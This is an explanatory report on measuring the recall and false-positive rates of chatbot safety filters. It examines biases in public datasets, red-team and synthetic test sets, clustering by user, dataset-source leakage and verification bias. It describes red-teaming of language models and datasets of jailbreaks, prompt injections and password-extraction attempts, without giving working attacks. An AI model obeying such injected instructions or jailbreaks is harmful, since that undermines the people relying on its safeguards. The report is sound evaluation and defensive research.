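Publishers clean demo data before releasing it, which can change its mix of languages and its share of harmful messages. ToxicChat is almost entirely in English, partly because Lin and colleagues removed messages in other languages. LMSYS-Chat-1M, which includes conversations from the same demo, has Portuguese, Russian, Chinese and Spanish among its five most common languages.

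Lin and colleagues collected 10,355 messages for ToxicChat, removed 189 that were unsuitable for release, and published the other 10,166. About 7.1% of the published messages are toxic. If all 189 removed messages were toxic too, the original share was 8.8%. The true figure is probably in between, since messages can be unsuitable for other reasons, such as containing personal information.

Ma and colleagues explain that the public version of WildChat excludes conversations flagged as toxic. This version is a poor source of harmful examples, because the only ones left are those the flagging tools missed. It can also make a filter's false-positive rate look too low. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 harmless conversations, and an earlier tool had wrongly flagged 60 of those 100. Once the publishers remove those 60, the filter makes 40 mistakes in 9,940 conversations, and its measured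 false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.4%.

Testers sometimes remove even more. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) estimates false alarms on about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, after excluding any that contained known unsafe keywords. Two of its detectors flagged none of the remaining conversations, and a third flagged 12% or 20%, depending on its threshold. Excluding conversations by keyword makes it less likely that harmful ones are counted as harmless. But it also removes the innocent conversations that a filter is most likely to flag by mistake, because they use alarming words, such as a nurse's question about overdoses. Even for conversations without the keywords, finding no false alarms in 1,000 independent cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 per million conversations.

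Conversation length can also matter. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) uses 2,000 WildChat conversations as "realistic traffic" to measure a detector's false alarms. The researchers dropped single-turn conversations, then chose from the rest to match the lengths of conversations in a set of human-written attacks. This keeps the detector from separating attacks from ordinary chats by length alone. But the resulting false-positive rate applies to harmless conversations about as long as the attacks, and it might be quite different for an operator whose users mostly ask one question and leave.

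Zheng and colleagues kept unsafe conversations, duplicates and low-quality messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M to reflect real-world use. The dataset therefore includes what look like batches of messages that scripts submitted to their website. A filter in a product that requires an account may receive far fewer of those.

### How the topics compare with ChatGPT and Claude

Companies that run large chatbots now publish statistics on how people use them. Ma and colleagues classified WildChat's Australian conversations and compared them with OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT use worldwide.

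| Share of conversations | WildChat, Australia | ChatGPT, worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 61.1% | 37.3% |
| Asking the chatbot to carry out a task | 74.8% | 39.8% |
| Writing | 33.2% | 28.1% |
| Practical guidance | 14.7% | 28.8% |
| Self-expression | 16.7% | 7.5% |

Ma and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect how Australians in particular use ChatGPT. But WildChat itself seems to account for at least part of them, because the share of work-related conversations in their WildChat samples from other countries was also above the worldwide ChatGPT figure: 40.9% for the United Kingdom, 51.0% for the United States, 53.0% for Canada and 83.8% for China. The two sources also cover different periods, and Ma and colleagues caution against treating the comparison as controlled.

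The shortage of practical guidance, which includes health questions, tutoring and how-to advice, matters for false positives because harmless questions of this kind can resemble harmful ones. If a filter wrongly flagged 10% of harmless guidance conversations and 1% of other harmless ones, its false-positive rate would be about 2.3% with the proportions in WildChat's Australian data and 3.6% with ChatGPT's.

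Statistics on ChatGPT itself also depend on the date and the group of users. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* summarizes a large study in which the share of messages seeking information grew from 14% to 24%. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella cite research published in 2025 that put the worldwide share of use for work at 27%, ten points below the figure Ma and colleagues use. Among their own participants, about a fifth of conversations were for work, about a fifth were for coursework, and 55% to 64% were personal, depending on the country. The low share for work partly reflects the sample, which included many students and few people with salaried office jobs.

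People use Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, more for coding. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time* reports that coding was the most common use, at 35%, in a sample of one million Claude conversations from February 2026. All technical help makes up 9% of the Australian WildChat data, and its share of ChatGPT use worldwide is slightly lower. Claude usage also varies by country. Anthropic reported in 2025 that coding made up more than half of it in India but about a third worldwide.

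Usage also changes as a product attracts new people. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026) describes a rise in personal questions about sports, product comparisons and home maintenance. It suggests that early users favored specialized tasks such as coding, while later users made a wider range of requests. Visitors to the 2023 demos were also early users, so their conversations may be a particularly poor guide to how people use a mass-market product in 2026.

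An operator can use these statistics to spot large gaps in a demo dataset, but should use statistics from the same kind of product as the one the filter is for. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 Report* (2026) separates conversations in its apps from requests that other companies' software sends directly to its models. The requests checked by a filter in a coding tool are more like the second group, even if the underlying model is the same.

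### How many people wrote the messages

As in the homework example, a few heavy users can make a large dataset less informative than it looks. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that story writing was the most common task in a random sample of WildChat. When they took only one conversation per IP address, explanation was the most common task, and story writing was less common than several others. They conclude that a small number of heavy users made story writing the most common task in the random sample.

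Part of the change may have occurred because the researchers also removed conversations whose first 20 characters matched those of another conversation. "Write a story about", followed by a space, is 20 characters long, so this step could have removed different people's requests for stories on unrelated subjects.

Taking one conversation per address also changes the unit from conversations to users. An operator who wants the false-positive rate across all conversations should keep the heavy users in and allow for a wider margin of error.

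Statisticians call this problem clustering, and measure its cost with the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate. Suppose a tester has n conversations, with m from each user. If all the results were independent, the variance of the estimated recall would be proportional to 1/n. But each conversation has m − 1 others from the same user, and if the filter catches one, it is more likely to catch the others. When the correlation between two results from the same user is ρ, adding up these links gives

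design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = n / design effect

WildChat reports that 211 users submitted 3,903 copies of one jailbreak prompt, an average of 18.5 per user. If the correlation within users is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 17.5 × 0.5, or about 9.75, which reduces the effective sample size to about 400. For a measured recall of 90%, the margin of error grows from 0.9 to 2.9 percentage points.

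The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and a tester would need to estimate the actual value from the filter's results. The effective sample size would be the full 3,903 with no correlation and 211 with perfect correlation, since a user's additional copies would then add no information.

The formula also assumes that every user sent the same number of copies. When they didn't, m has to be the group size averaged over conversations rather than users, which gives heavy users more weight. If one of the 211 users had sent 2,000 of the copies and the others had sent equal shares of the rest, m would be about 1,029 and the effective sample size only about 8.

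Even if every user were equally represented, a tester could learn little about jailbreaks in general from these conversations, because they all contain the same prompt. A filter that recognizes that prompt will probably catch almost every copy, whoever sent it. To estimate recall on all kinds of jailbreaks, a tester should group conversations by prompt as well as by user.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella show how much clustering by user can matter. Their 202,590 conversations come from 1,252 people, with a mean of 162 each and a median of 60. To calculate margins of error, they repeatedly resampled users at random, kept all of each sampled user's conversations, and recalculated the result. In Pakistan, coursework made up 33% of women's conversations and 21% of men's. If the nearly 30,000 conversations there had been independent, a 12-point gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. But they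 came from only 206 people, 50 of them women, and the 95% interval for the gap included zero.

Ma and colleagues found that self-expression, which includes small talk, role play and personal reflection, rose from under 14% of Australian conversations in WildChat in December 2024 to 60% in June 2025. They suggest that people were finding more personal uses for ChatGPT. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella saw a similar but much smaller rise among their participants, using a related category that reached roughly a fifth of conversations. Clustering might also explain the trend in WildChat, because Ma and colleagues counted conversations, and a few very active users could have produced much of the rise.

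A tester can check whether a few users account for many of the conversations in WildChat by grouping them by hashed IP address, an imperfect stand-in for the user. LMSYS-Chat-1M gives each conversation an ID but doesn't identify the user, and ToxicChat comes from an anonymous demo. For these two datasets, a tester can look for repeated wording, as Zheng and colleagues did when they found two topic groups full of messages built on the same templates. This won't reveal a user who sends many differently worded requests, so a margin of error that treats the messages left after removing repeats as independent is probably too narrow.

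## Checking red-team, hand-built and synthetic data

Visitors to a public demo usually want something from it, whereas red-teamers, experts and language models write items for the test. These items are usually meant to be harder or more harmful than ordinary conversations. A tester who relies on them should find out why the makers chose them, who or what wrote them, and whether the harmful and harmless ones came from the same source.

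### Cases chosen for being hard or severe

Purposive sampling means picking cases for a property they have rather than at random. For example, a teacher advising the homework helper might collect 200 messages about self-harm that she thinks a filter could miss. If the filter passes 30 of them, the company knows that the failure exists and has 30 examples for its engineers to study. It can't conclude that the filter misses 15% of all self-harm messages, because nobody has measured how often pupils write messages like the ones she picked.

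Purposive samples work well for finding a filter's worst failures, but they can mislead when a tester uses them to compare filters. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful messages, and their mistakes are unrelated. On a test set built from one filter's misses, that filter has a recall of 0% and the other 90%, although they are equally good.

Developers do collect data this way. Rao and colleagues looked at which replies an early version of their classifier mislabeled, then had GPT-4 write more replies of the same kinds. They used the new replies for training, which is sensible. In a test set, such replies would bias the results against the filter whose errors they were based on.

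### Anthropic's red-team data from 2022

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attempts by 324 crowdworkers in the United States to make Anthropic's language models misbehave. Anthropic recruited 307 of the workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 17 on Upwork, a site for freelancers.

Only 115 of the workers filled in a survey about themselves. None of those 115 was aged 18 to 24, and two were 65 or older. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether different kinds of people wrote different attacks.

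About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attempts. If those 50 had each made the same number, and the other 274 had split the rest equally, the average group size in the design-effect formula would be about 504. Even with a correlation of 0.1 between a filter's results on two attempts by the same worker, the effective sample size would be about 760. Pay may have encouraged repetition, since workers on Mechanical Turk earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. Some of them reused a fill-in-the-blank request for insults, changing only the target and the first letter.

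This concentration did less damage to the study's own comparison of language models. Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to models at random, and their main results held up when they controlled for the most prolific and most skilled workers. These safeguards don't protect estimates of a filter's recall made from the same data.

The instructions also shaped the topics. Workers were told to get the model to say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things", to avoid obvious profanity, and to choose subjects within their own tolerance for risk. Reviewers later tagged a random sample of 1,000 attempts. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behavior such as lying, and bullying. Self-harm and child abuse were less common, and the researchers saw no attempts to obtain malicious code. Recall on this data depends heavily on how a filter handles offensive and violent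 language, while recall on WildChat depends mostly on how it handles sexual content. A school would learn little from either dataset about how often its filter misses messages about self-harm.

Anthropic's staff also found kinds of attack that succeeded but are absent from the released data. These are empty groups, which most users of the dataset could not discover from the data alone.

The replies in the dataset are also a biased sample, because at each turn the worker saw two replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. If each reply had a 10% chance of being harmful, independently of the other, 19% of the chosen replies would be harmful. An output filter's precision would therefore be higher on the chosen replies than on everything the model wrote.

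Later projects have recruited a wider range of people. In *STAR* (2024), another red-teaming project, 24.3% of participants were Black and 12.8% were Hispanic, compared with 8.7% and 0.9% of those who answered Anthropic's survey. But all the participants lived in the United States, so neither dataset shows how people elsewhere would phrase a harmful request.

### Where WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0 came from

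Newer datasets combine several sources, and language models often write most of the text. Rao and colleagues built WildGuardMix to train and test their filter. The test part, WildGuardTest, is one of the six sets compared earlier.

| Who or what wrote the items | Training part | Test part |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 75,380 (87%) | All |
| Paid annotators, for earlier datasets | 9,491 (11%) | None |
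| Users of public chatbots | 1,888 (2%) | None |

People labeled the items in WildGuardTest but didn't write them. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic data may not fully match what people type. A filter's score on WildGuardTest therefore measures how well it handles machine-written prompts and replies.

Some of the annotator-written items in the training set come from Anthropic's red-team dataset, so the habits of the same 50 or so workers may affect filters trained years later.

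Aegis 2.0, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, succeeds the Aegis test set discussed earlier. About 49% of its 34,248 samples are prompts with no reply (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025, *AEGIS2.0*). Another 36% have a reply from Mistral-7B, an older open model that often complied with harmful requests. The other 15% have a refusal from Google's Gemma 2, which the team had instructed to refuse. No reply came from a product in use, and Ghosh and colleagues list their reliance on one main response model as a limitation. An output filter could catch Mistral-7B's blunt compliance and still miss a harmful reply from a newer model that writes differently.

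Aegis 2.0 takes its prompts from more varied sources: an Anthropic dataset of conversations with crowdworkers, a collection of jailbreaks that people had used in practice, and two further safety datasets, AART and Do-Not-Answer. Ghosh and colleagues describe the prompts as coming from real-world interactions, but AART is a method for getting a language model to write red-team prompts. Their account of how they chose the prompts doesn't give each source's share, so it doesn't show how much of a filter's score on Aegis 2.0 reflects its performance on human-written prompts.

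### What a generator over-represents and leaves out

When a language model writes test data, its instructions largely determine what the data contains. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues had models write harmful prompts for 13 subcategories of harm. For the direct harmless prompts, they asked GPT-4 for two types: questions that look dangerous but aren't, such as how to "kill" a computer process, and questions about sensitive topics that are safe to answer. These are useful hard cases, but the dataset contains little of the small talk, translation and homework that make up much ordinary traffic.

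The adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix draw indirectly on real conversations. The team used OpenAI's moderation tool to find potentially harmful messages in LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, had GPT-4 extract the tactics in them, and then combined two to seven tactics in each new prompt. Tactics that appeared only in messages the tool failed to flag couldn't enter the collection. This gap could be large, since the tool caught under 12% of toxic messages in ToxicChat. The new prompts also combine tactics whether or not real users often do.

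Some harms are scarce in a dataset because its creators didn't request enough examples of them. Ghosh and colleagues analyzed the topics in WildGuardMix and found that suicide, self-harm and the sexual abuse of children were poorly represented. They acknowledge that their own dataset has too few examples of threats and of sexual content involving minors.

A generator can also put an unusual feature in every prompt it writes. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a simple set of synthetic medical questions as a baseline for its own method. The instructions for generating them required every question to include a specific symptom, a demand for advice, a reason for urgency and an attempt to get around the model's refusal. Many people who ask a chatbot about a rash include none of the last three. One filter passed only 1.7% of the synthetic questions as safe, compared with 67.1%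 of medical questions from human-written datasets. The researchers note that the filters they tested had no suitable category for medical advice, so this filter may have been reacting to the attempted workaround.

Cheng, Gentile and colleagues (2025) point out in *Backprompting* that people curated most public training datasets, whereas an output filter in a product reads text from a language model. Companies that hold records of that text rarely share them. The researchers, most of them at IBM, tried to imitate such text by taking passages from public datasets, having a model guess what question each passage might answer, and then having the model answer that question.

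The results read like a chatbot's replies, but their content often differed from the original passages. Of the new texts based on one dataset of health advice, 54% still contained health advice, compared with 18% for another dataset. A tester therefore can't copy the label from the original passage to the generated one. The questions also come from the passages the researchers happened to have, so the replies may have a realistic style without the mix of subjects that any product's users ask about.

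### How much the choice of generator can matter

Rashid and colleagues at Google built NodeSyn to write more specific queries than a simple prompt produces. A model first divides a subject such as self-harm into topics, subtopics and keywords. NodeSyn then searches for published sources and relevant groups of people, such as researchers or healthcare workers. A final model writes queries from those details. The team ran three filters on self-harm queries from NodeSyn and two other sources. The table shows the share of queries that each filter passed as safe.

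| Filter | Human-written | Simple synthetic | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard Model A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| Guard Model B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| Guard Model C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

Guard Model B let through 13.7% of the human-written queries but 56.4% of those from NodeSyn. A buyer who saw only the results on the human-written or simple synthetic queries would expect it to catch nearly nine in ten. The ranking of the models also depends on the data. Guard Model B did best on the human-written queries, while Guard Model C did worst on them and best on both synthetic sets.

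Rashid and colleagues suggest that the filters recognize explicit content but miss messages whose meaning depends on context. They may be right, but their comparison treats every query passed by a filter as a failure. Some NodeSyn queries are written from the point of view of researchers or healthcare professionals, and a nurse's question about a patient's earlier self-harm may be harmless under a filter's policy. Reviewers checked that the queries were relevant to self-harm, but a filter shouldn't necessarily flag every relevant query. To measure recall, a tester would need to label each query under the filter's own policy.

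None of the three sets is a sample of what people send to chatbots. The human-written queries come from research on detecting suicidal thoughts in social media forums, where people write to other people. For the simple synthetic queries, the researchers told a model to act as a red-team tester and write something to test a safety filter. In NodeSyn, the list of topics and keywords affects how often each subject appears, regardless of how often users bring it up. The 56.4% is good evidence that Guard Model B treats some kinds of self-harm query very differently from others, but a school can't use it to estimate how many pupils' messages the filter will miss.

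### Taking harmful and harmless cases from different sources

Testers often take harmful examples from a red-team set and harmless ones from another source, such as a collection of everyday instructions, because each source already has its label. But the two groups then differ in more than harm. The red-team prompts may be longer, ruder or full of role-play, while the instructions are short and polite. A filter can score well by detecting those differences, which may be much weaker in real traffic.

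Medical researchers know this problem from studies of diagnostic tests. In one common design, they run a test on patients known to have a disease and on a separate group of healthy volunteers. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of sources of bias, explains that the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the volunteers the "healthiest of the healthy". Advanced disease is easier to detect, which raises recall (called sensitivity in medicine). Healthy volunteers rarely have other conditions that resemble the disease, which lowers the false-positive rate. Doctors in a clinic mostly need the test for people between those extremes.

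Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests*, measured the effect across 184 studies of 218 tests. They used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both kinds of error in one number:

diagnostic odds ratio = [recall / (1 − recall)] / [false-positive rate / (1 − false-positive rate)]

A higher ratio means a better test. The filter in the first section, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, has a ratio of 4 / 0.0526, or 76. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with separate groups of patients and healthy people gave ratios about 3.0 times as high as studies without this flaw (95% interval 2.0 to 4.5).

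If the filter's score were inflated by the same factor, its true ratio would be about 25. That would mean a recall of 57% instead of 80% at a false-positive rate of 5%, or a false-positive rate of nearly 14% at a recall of 80%. The factor of three is an average over medical tests, so it is not a suitable correction for filters, but it does show that this design can make a mediocre test look good.

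UCSF's textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* explains that sampling people with and without a disease separately provides no information about the chance that a person has the disease, either before or after the test result. The same applies to a filter test that combines separate harmful and harmless sets, because the tester chooses what share of the examples is harmful.

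The main fault is using separate sources, since choosing how many cases of each kind to include need not bias the results. In *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research*, Biesheuvel, Vergouwe and colleagues (2008) started with 1,295 consecutive patients whose doctors suspected a blood clot in a deep vein. They repeatedly drew samples with one to four patients without a clot for each patient with one. Estimates from these samples were very similar to those from the full group. For one blood test, precision was 0.30 in both.

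This worked because everyone came from the same population of patients with suspicious symptoms, and the researchers knew how many patients each person in the sample represented. A company can do the same with its own traffic by sampling harmful and harmless conversations from one log at different rates. But if a test combines red-team prompts with somebody else's emails, changing how many of each it includes won't fix it.

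### Leaving a whole dataset out of training

A filter may have an advantage on data made the same way as its training data. Ghosh and colleagues compared a filter trained on Aegis 2.0 with WildGuard, which Rao and colleagues trained on WildGuardMix. The table gives both filters' F1 scores on prompts.

| Filter | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 test set |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 81.9 |
| Filter trained on Aegis 2.0 | 82.1 | 86.8 |

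Each filter comes first on its own developers' test set. Differences in policy could explain some of this, and the pattern is weaker for replies, where the two filters score almost the same on WildGuardTest. Still, a test set split off from the training data can't show how much of a filter's success depends on features specific to that dataset.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how large that effect can be, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious. Besides harmful requests and jailbreaks, the datasets cover attempts to extract secret information from a model. Many also contain prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as emails. Fomin merged one small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17 for the main test. Six were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless, so recognizing the dataset was enough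 to know the label of any sample from those 11.

Fomin's main classifier is a simple statistical model whose input is the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta. He tested it with ordinary cross-validation, in which he divided the pooled data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test. Every dataset then appeared in both training and testing. He also trained the classifier on all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

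He scored both by AUC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious sample a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.997 on the official test splits that some datasets supply, but it fell to 0.912 with whole datasets left out. The share of pairs in which the harmless sample scored higher rose from 0.4% under cross-validation to 8.8%. Versions built on three other language models all scored at least 0.998 under cross-validation, but only between 0.829 and 0.920 with whole datasets left out.

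Six datasets came with official test splits, which allowed Fomin to compare accuracy on each one with and without training on the same source.

| Dataset | Contents | Same source in training | Source left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | Jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
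| qualifire | Jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| enron | Company emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| deepset | Overridden instructions, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | Manipulated context, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The Enron emails are all harmless, so any error on them is a false positive. The false-positive rate was 0.8% when the classifier had trained on other Enron emails and 17.4% when it hadn't. A developer who saw only the 0.8% would expect far too few false positives on email from a new source. The two accuracy figures in each row come from different samples, which adds some noise. The gap for deepset could be due to chance, because its test split has only 116 items.

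Datasets with a single label don't account for the whole drop. Among five datasets that mix malicious and harmless samples, the average gap was still 12.5 points. (Fomin left out a sixth because 95% of it was malicious.)

### Why the scores fell, and what failed to fix them

Fomin trained another classifier to identify which dataset a sample came from. It was right 96.6% of the time when it used features that a separate tool extracts from the activations, and 89.1% of the time when it used the raw activations, as the main classifier does. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right only about 14% of the time. The main classifier, which was meant to detect harm, therefore had access to information that identifies a sample's source.

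Fomin also looked for shortcuts, features whose value to the classifier depended on a particular dataset being in the training data. Of the 50 most influential features, 14 met his definition, though the share ranged from 14% to 56% depending on where he set the cutoff. Removing those 14 changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, because other features made up for them. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts cause the gap.

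None of the seven corrections closed the gap. Training the classifier to ignore the source raised results on left-out datasets by 0.4 points. Giving small datasets more weight lowered those results by 0.5 or 1.0 points, depending on the formula, and balancing the kinds of attack lowered them by 0.8. Balancing malicious and harmless samples made almost no difference. Deleting shortcut features from a version built on Google's Gemma 3 gave the best result, a gain of 0.7 points.

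The remaining correction removed the patterns in the activations that best distinguished one dataset from another, and it made results 1.75 points worse. Removing the same number of patterns at random had almost no effect. Fomin suggests that the patterns that identify a sample's source overlap with those that indicate harm, so removing them also removes some of the information about harm. The correction's effect varied widely, with one dataset gaining 21 points and another losing 34. He tried only a limited range of settings, so a better correction may exist.

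Fomin works at Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, so his comparisons with existing products deserve some caution. At a strict threshold, his classifier flagged 3.7% of harmless samples and caught 59.5% of jailbreaks, while Meta's Llama Guard flagged 3.0% and caught 28.9%. But Llama Guard caught 97.4% of directly harmful requests, compared with 64.7% for his classifier. He also tested two specialized detectors for prompt injection. One caught none of the harmful requests, and the other caught nearly all of them but flagged 82.4% of harmless samples. The main finding is less suspect, because the inflated scores belong to Fomin's own classifiers and he has released the code for others to check.

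### Why a left-out dataset is still not deployed traffic

Leaving a whole dataset out of training is a much better test than splitting one dataset into training and test portions, and a tester with several public datasets can do it with little effort when the filter is quick to train. In Fomin's tests, recall was 90.8% on AdvBench and 42.8% on HarmBench, two sets of harmful requests. The false-positive rate was 0.4% on one set of everyday instructions and 17.4% on the Enron emails. These results still cover only public datasets, and as with the six test sets compared earlier, their average doesn't measure how the filter performs on any product's traffic.

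Public datasets also resemble one another. When Fomin left AdvBench and HarmBench out of training together, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%, because training on either one had helped the classifier with the other. About a tenth of the samples, all harmless prompts, had exact copies in other datasets, so leaving out one dataset didn't always remove its contents from training. Shared origins can be harder to see. WildJailbreak, which Fomin also used, and the adversarial part of WildGuardMix both rely on a method that collects tactics from the same two public chatbot datasets. If a filter were trained on one and tested on the other, the test prompts would have new wording but many familiar tactics.

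Fomin warns that his test understates the drop in deployment when the datasets share methods, and that it could err in either direction when they don't represent production traffic. A homework helper's messages might be easier for a filter than a dataset of elaborate jailbreaks, or harder because pupils use slang that none of the datasets contains. Leaving out one dataset at a time can't show how a filter handles a kind of conversation that is missing from all 18. A large drop is a good reason to distrust a filter's original score, but finding the correct score requires labeled conversations from the product.

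## Checking which conversations were labelled

A random sample of a product's own conversations can still produce a biased test set if an existing filter, a complaint or a user rating decides which ones people label. Suppose the homework helper's engineers draw 10,000 conversations at random, but ask teachers to label only the 200 that the current filter flagged. The engineers would learn nothing about harmful messages in the other 9,800. Recall calculated from those 200 would be 100%, because the filter flagged all of them.

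Checking only the posts that moderators marked as harmful cannot reveal the harmful posts they missed. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) studied Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderators' decisions. They read 1,000 posts that Bluesky's default moderation service had marked as harmful, and agreed with 83.7% of the decisions. They also read 1,000 random posts and found 4.5 times as many harmful ones as the service had, which puts its recall at about 22%. The 22% is much less certain than the 83.7%, because the researchers applied their own judgment of what counts as harmful and a random 1,000 posts probably includes few harmful ones.

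### Partial verification bias

Medical researchers have the same problem when the best test for a disease, the equivalent of the human label for a harm filter, is invasive or expensive. Doctors can biopsy a suspicious spot on a scan, but if the scan is clear, they don't know where to biopsy. If only some patients get the definitive test, and earlier results influence which ones, estimates of the scan's accuracy will suffer from partial verification bias, as de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*.

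Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients.

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Disease found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan's recall is 50 of 55, or 91%, and its false-positive rate is 25 of 60, or 42%. A standard correction, from the statisticians Begg and Greenes, assumes that patients without a biopsy have the disease as often as biopsied patients with the same scan result. That gives 67 people with the disease among the 100 abnormal scans and 50 among the 400 normal ones. The corrected recall is 67 of 117, or 57%, and the corrected false-positive rate is 33 of 383, or 9%, so using only the biopsied patients made both rates look much too high.

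Precision is 67% with or without the correction, because it depends only on patients with abnormal scans. This holds only if the scan result alone determined who had a biopsy. If doctors also considered symptoms, even precision could be wrong, and the correction would have to include those symptoms. de Groot and colleagues point out that the data can't show whether some unrecorded factor influenced who had a biopsy.

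A team that sends reviewers every conversation flagged by any of three filters needs a version of the correction that uses all three results. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (2022) describes such a version for medical screening tests.

The correction is also unreliable when reviewers find very few missed cases. If the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found one case of disease instead of five, corrected recall would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which about 10% had the definitive test. The true AUC was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ran from 0.58 to 0.86. These estimates were about as imprecise as those from a study of 100 patients who all had the definitive test. Reviewers testing a good filter will often find few missed cases, because it lets few harmful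 messages through.

### How ToxicChat's creators chose what to label

Lin and colleagues started with a random sample of messages from the Vicuna demo, but reading them all would have taken too long. They ran two moderation tools on the 720 messages in their trial set to see whether either could reduce the reading. No threshold on either tool cleanly separated toxic messages from harmless ones. However, messages that scored very low on Perspective API, a tool trained on comments from sites such as Wikipedia, were almost always harmless. The team therefore presumed any message scoring below about 0.04 was harmless.

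| Group | Messages | Labeled by people |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, low Perspective score | 4,668 | None |
| First stage, higher score | 2,931 | All |
| Second stage | 2,756 | All |

In the trial, this rule missed 1 of 48 toxic messages, or 2%. With so few toxic messages, the 95% interval for the true miss rate extends to about 11%. The true rate could be higher still, because the team chose the threshold using the same 720 messages.

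Lin and colleagues score filters only on the human-labeled part of the test half, and developers still do the same. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) uses 2,853 human-labeled messages, 362 of them harmful, and *ExpGuard* (2026) uses a ToxicChat test set of the same size. Lin and colleagues expected that leaving out the other messages would have little or no effect on a filter's measured quality. This is wrong for the false-positive rate, though it is reasonable for recall and precision if the rule missed few toxic messages and the filter flags few of the messages left out.

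Suppose that 540 of the 7,599 first-stage messages are toxic, that people labeled all 540, and that a filter raises 100 false alarms, all on labeled messages. The labeled part contains 2,391 harmless messages, so the measured false-positive rate is 4.2%. The full first stage contains 7,059 harmless messages, so the actual rate is 1.4%. The measured rate is about three times the actual rate because the screening removed thousands of harmless messages that the filter handled correctly.

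If the filter also wrongly flagged 1% of the unlabeled messages, it would raise another 47 false alarms, and the actual false-positive rate would be 2.1%. If it caught 432 of the toxic messages, its precision would be 75% instead of the measured 81%.

The distortion is smaller in the published test half because people labeled every message in the second stage. The test half has 2,491 harmless messages with human labels and roughly 2,230 that the team presumed harmless. If a filter raised 100 false alarms, all on labeled messages, the measured false-alarm rate would be 4.0% and the actual rate about 2.1%.

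### Filters with the same blind spots as the screening tool

The screening can also make a filter's recall look too high. At its recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective API caught only 2.7% of ToxicChat's toxic messages and 1.2% of its jailbreaks. The team's much lower threshold catches far more, but a politely worded harmful request might still score below it. Annotators would never see such a request, so missing it would not lower a filter's measured recall.

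Suppose the first stage contains 600 toxic messages and the team presumed 60 of them harmless. The trial can't rule out this 10% miss rate. Filter A was trained on comments similar to Perspective API's and misses the same polite requests. Filter B is slightly worse at catching openly abusive messages but good at catching polite requests.

| Filter | Caught among 540 labeled | Caught among 60 unlabeled | Measured recall | True recall |
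|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 432 | 0 | 80% | 72% |
| B | 405 | 57 | 75% | 77% |

A buyer who saw only the measured recall would choose the wrong filter. Adding the second stage would help a little, since people read its low-scoring messages too. If that stage had the same mix of messages, filter A's measured recall would fall to about 78% and filter B's would rise to about 76%, so A would still wrongly rank above B.

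If testers instead scored filters on every message and counted the unread ones as harmless, they would be treating a low Perspective score as equal to a human label. Filter B's 57 correct catches would become false alarms, adding 0.8 percentage points to its false-positive rate. Medical researchers call this differential verification bias.

de Groot and colleagues describe a study of a simple test for elbow fractures in which patients who tested positive were supposed to get an X-ray and the others a phone call a week or so later. Contrary to the protocol, 181 patients who tested negative had X-rays anyway. De Groot and colleagues used those X-rays to correct the results, on the assumption that chance alone determined which of the patients who tested negative had one. The corrected share of negative results that were right fell below the 97% that doctors wanted. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies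 in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a test look too good on both kinds of error.

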